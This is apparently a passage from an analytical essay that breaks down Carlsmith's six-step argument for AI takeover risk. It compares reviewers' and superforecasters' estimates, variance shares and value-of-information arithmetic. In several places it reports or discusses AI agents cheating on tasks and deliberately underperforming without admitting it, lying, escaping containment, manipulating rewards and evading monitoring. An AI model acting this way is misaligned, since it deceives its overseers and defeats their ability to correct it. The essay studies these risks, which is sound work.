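Thorstad's answers are the main reason that alignment and containment seem to cause most of the spread. The natural logarithm of his 0.1% for alignment is −6.9, while the mean logarithm for the nine reviewers is −1.3. The squared difference is 31.1, out of a total of 37.2 for all nine. Without his answers, the variance of the alignment link falls by more than 90%, and damage becomes the largest source of spread.

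Damage's new position also depends on a single answer, the 10% given by an anonymous software engineer. If the modeller leaves out that answer too, alignment returns to first place with 32%, followed by containment with 29% and damage with only 9%. With so few reviewers, the log method can put almost any of these three links first, depending on whose answers the modeller trusts.

The probability method gives a steadier picture.

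| Link | Share, nine reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 7% | 14% |
| 2. Incentives | 7% | 5% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 17% | 14% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 13% | 19% |
| 5. Containment fails | 21% | 20% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 2% | 4% |
| Interactions | 33% | 24% |

Containment ranks first in both columns, although its lead over damage is very small when Thorstad is excluded. The interactions are large because several links are very uncertain at once. For example, learning that alignment is hard matters much more to someone who expects containment to fail.

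Whether to leave Thorstad out is a matter of judgement. In the discussion under Carlsmith's collection of reviews, one reader found Thorstad's total laughable, and another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with very low probabilities. A third suggested that forecasters might hesitate more before giving a premise a probability close to zero than before giving it 100%, since giving it 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it out of the argument.

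Less extreme answers can also be unreliable. The reviewer Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his six answers multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of per cent. If a careful reviewer's result can differ this much from what he expected, some of the spread in the table probably comes from how hard the questions are to answer.

### When the same people are low on several links

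Both methods assume independent links, but the reviewers' answers are far from independent. If each reviewer's six answers are kept together, the variance of the nine log totals is 17.2, compared with 7.4 if the links are treated as independent. Covariances between links therefore account for more than half of the spread. This is still true without Thorstad, with variances of 2.6 and 1.3.

No calculation can determine which of two links their covariance belongs to, so a common convention splits it equally between them. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad, containment and alignment then each account for 25% of the spread, feasibility for 20%, damage for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for 2%. Damage's share falls from 36% to 17% because the engineer who estimated damage at 10% also estimated alignment at 80% and containment at 90%, so the low answer partly cancels the high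 ones.

An equal split of the spread between links can still mislead a funder, because the table has no row for a belief that affects both links. The logarithms of the eight reviewers' answers on alignment and containment have a correlation of 0.74, perhaps because of one such belief. Someone who thinks people generally notice and fix dangerous technology in time will give low answers to both questions. Research on that belief could narrow the spread in both links at once.

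### Who disagrees about containment

Bates looked for the most important link in another way, by comparing runs of his simulation with a total risk below 3% to runs above 35% and checking which links had different values in the two groups. The values for incentives were almost the same in both, so learning more about incentives would do little to show whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world.

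The two links that best separated the groups were that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task (with a dividing line at about 60%) and containment (about 50%). Bates set the first aside because a low value makes an out-of-control catastrophe less likely only by making a deliberate one more likely. That left containment as the most informative link for scenarios in which people lose control.

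However, his essay is inconsistent about this. In the analysis he names containment, but in the conclusion of the forum version he says the best early sign of a low-risk world is the chance that alignment turns out to be easy. He says the same in the summary of another version, so the sentence in the conclusion may be left over from a draft. His graphs give some support for alignment. Many of the low-risk runs had a value of 20% or less on that link, but almost none of the high-risk runs did. A convincing discovery that alignment is easy would be very reassuring, but that doesn't make it likely.

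The averages in his survey table don't support his further suggestion that a 60% chance of containing a hostile AI would make a low-risk world very likely. With the other five links at those averages, a 40% chance that containment fails gives a total risk of 13%. The chance of failure would have to drop to about 9% to bring the total below 3%.

The self-described experts in Bates's survey put the chance that containment fails at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at roughly one in two. Bates concluded that the best way to make more people worry about AI is to convince them that containment is hard, since they already agree that alignment is hard. But the gap could also come from selection, since he admits there is bias in who becomes an expert.

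The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the six premises, and its table labels ten of them as AI experts. Working alone, these ten gave a median probability of 13.5% that containment would fail, and the other eleven gave a median of 10%. Because the AI experts' median was only slightly higher, selection is a more plausible explanation for the gap in Bates's survey, though both groups are small.

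The superforecasters then discussed the questions as a team, others joined in, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith compares the final medians with his own estimates.

| Link | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' answer as a multiple of Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 1.5 |
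| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 5. Containment fails | 40% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.4 |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **0.04** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three links, including alignment. They reached a lower total because they expected people to prevent the worst damage, stop it from spreading and perhaps keep a worthwhile future even after losing control. Raising only their probability that the damage spreads, from 5% to 40%, would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 1.7%. Their direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%, about five times the original product.

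The probability method also gives containment the largest individual share among the 20 superforecasters who answered every question, with damage second. The log method fails here because the table lists one containment answer as 0.0%. If that means exactly zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the link's variance has no finite value.

In the MTAIR project's numerical model, feasibility looks like the most uncertain link because its curve is almost flat, while the curve for the last premise is concentrated near 100%. A flat distribution has a log variance of exactly 1, more than five times the 0.18 calculated from the nine reviewers' answers. Its variance is higher because it includes values close to zero, whereas none of the nine reviewers went below 25%. Fitting a smooth curve to a link's estimates can therefore multiply that link's share of the variance.

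Pilditch's network has no containment link, but its most influential input is closely related to containment. That input is how many means of causing a catastrophe are available to an AGI that is trying to cause one.

### When a link is worth studying

A link that accounts for a large share of the variance is worth researching only if research can narrow the uncertainty about it and the result could change what somebody does. The value of information combines these conditions by measuring how much learning something before a decision improves the expected result of that decision.

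In the example with two links, the average risk is 24%. Suppose a government can remove that risk with a precaution whose downsides it considers as bad as a 20% chance of takeover. Without further research, it should take the precaution, because 20% is less than 24%.

Learning the true value of the second link would be worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution whether the risk turned out to be 22% or 26%. Learning the true value of the first link would show the risk to be about 4% or 44%. The government would then buy the precaution only if the risk was the higher figure, which would reduce its average cost from 20 to 12.2, so the information would be worth 7.8.

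Real studies can be wrong. A study of the first link that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 3.9, half as much as one that is always right. A study that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, even though the link accounts for 98% of the variance. The risk would still be 20.1% after a reassuring result, so the government would buy the precaution anyway.

Research could narrow the uncertainty about some links of a takeover chain much more than others. Developers will settle the feasibility question as they build more capable systems. Researchers can run alignment experiments on existing systems, although these may be a poor guide to stronger ones. They can also test parts of the containment question, such as whether monitoring catches an AI agent that tries to evade it, or how quickly a company can shut down a misbehaving system. But no exercise can reproduce a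 whole society's response to a hostile system more capable than any that exists.

More evidence would narrow the spread least on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to their median. More forecasting would not settle a disagreement between two people who expect the same outcome but differ on how bad it would be.

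### What events have settled

When Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021, nobody knew whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence for two of the three properties in his definition, advanced capability and agentic planning. Strategic awareness, the third, is harder to judge, because success at a task doesn't show how well a system understands what it could do with power over people. The second premise also looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021, since companies compete to build and sell agents that plan and act on their own.

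Setting both premises to 100% raises Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 9.9% (40% × 65% × 40% × 95%). Setting both to 95% gives 8.9%. The same change raises the median of the nine reviewers' totals from 3.5% to 8.0%, and the mean from 11.2% to 20.3%.

This arithmetic keeps the later estimates fixed, but early arrival is a reason to change some of them. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about the third premise was that 50 years is a long time for alignment research to make progress. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have much less time. The 9.9% therefore updates only two premises and is not an estimate of what he would say now.

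Settling these two premises removes little of the disagreement. They account for only 5% of the log variance among the nine reviewers, or 19% excluding Thorstad. Even with both set to 100%, the reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00015% to 63%.

The evidence on alignment is more mixed. In 2026, testers caught AI agents cheating on tasks and, without admitting it, doing worse work than they could. Carlsmith expected comparatively weak systems to show problems of this general kind. He called early cases of misaligned power-seeking "warning shots" and gave as examples lying to people, breaking out of contained environments and manipulating reward channels. He thought such behaviour would be important evidence about how well the methods used to build the systems align them.

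The recent failures have narrowed the range for the third premise mainly at its lower end, by making very low estimates, such as Thorstad's 0.1%, harder to defend. They do much less to show whether the right estimate is 40% or 80%, because cheating on a task differs from seeking power over people, and the premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

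Better behaviour in future tests would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system can better predict whether people will notice an attempt to seek power, so warning shots may become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Training can add to the problem, because a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers can detect.

A warning shot can also move links in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious incident raises the alignment link from 40% to 60%, but the reaction to it cuts the damage link from 65% to 50% and the containment link from 40% to 30%. With the first two premises at 100%, the total falls from 9.9% to 8.6%. Carlsmith warns against relying on such a reaction, because people can recognise a problem without solving it, and some developers may continue because they think the risk is lower or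 are willing to accept it for profit. He compares this to climate change, which scientists understood long before governments acted on it.

Estimates for the damage and containment links have hardly narrowed. No AI system has yet caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, but more than 40 years remain before Carlsmith's deadline. Catching a misbehaving agent shows that people can correct systems at that level of ability, but the containment link concerns systems that have already defeated such corrections on an enormous scale.

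### Where a fast takeover fits

None of the six links represents a fast takeover. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often combine under that term: a rapid rise in AI capability, a rise much faster than past trends suggest, a rise that leaves one group far ahead, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks any of these could matter, but his argument assumes none of them because he believes serious risks can arise without them.

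The speed at which AI capabilities rise affects several links at once, because a rapid rise leaves researchers and governments less time to act between the first warning shots and the arrival of highly capable systems. The chain has no separate link for a fast takeover. Containment comes closest, because it covers the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment, but in a very fast takeover those two links could occur almost together.

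A variance share calculated link by link can miss a factor that affects several links at once, such as how fast capability rises. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast rise. If it happens, the damage and containment links are both 90%. Otherwise they are 50% and 25%. These invented figures give a 26% chance that both links hold, the same as Carlsmith's 65% × 40%. With the first two premises settled and his estimates for alignment and catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. Learning that the rise would be fast would raise the total to 31%, and learning that it would be slow would lower it to about 5%. To give speed a variance share, a modeller would have to add it as a separate variable, with arrows to the links it affects.
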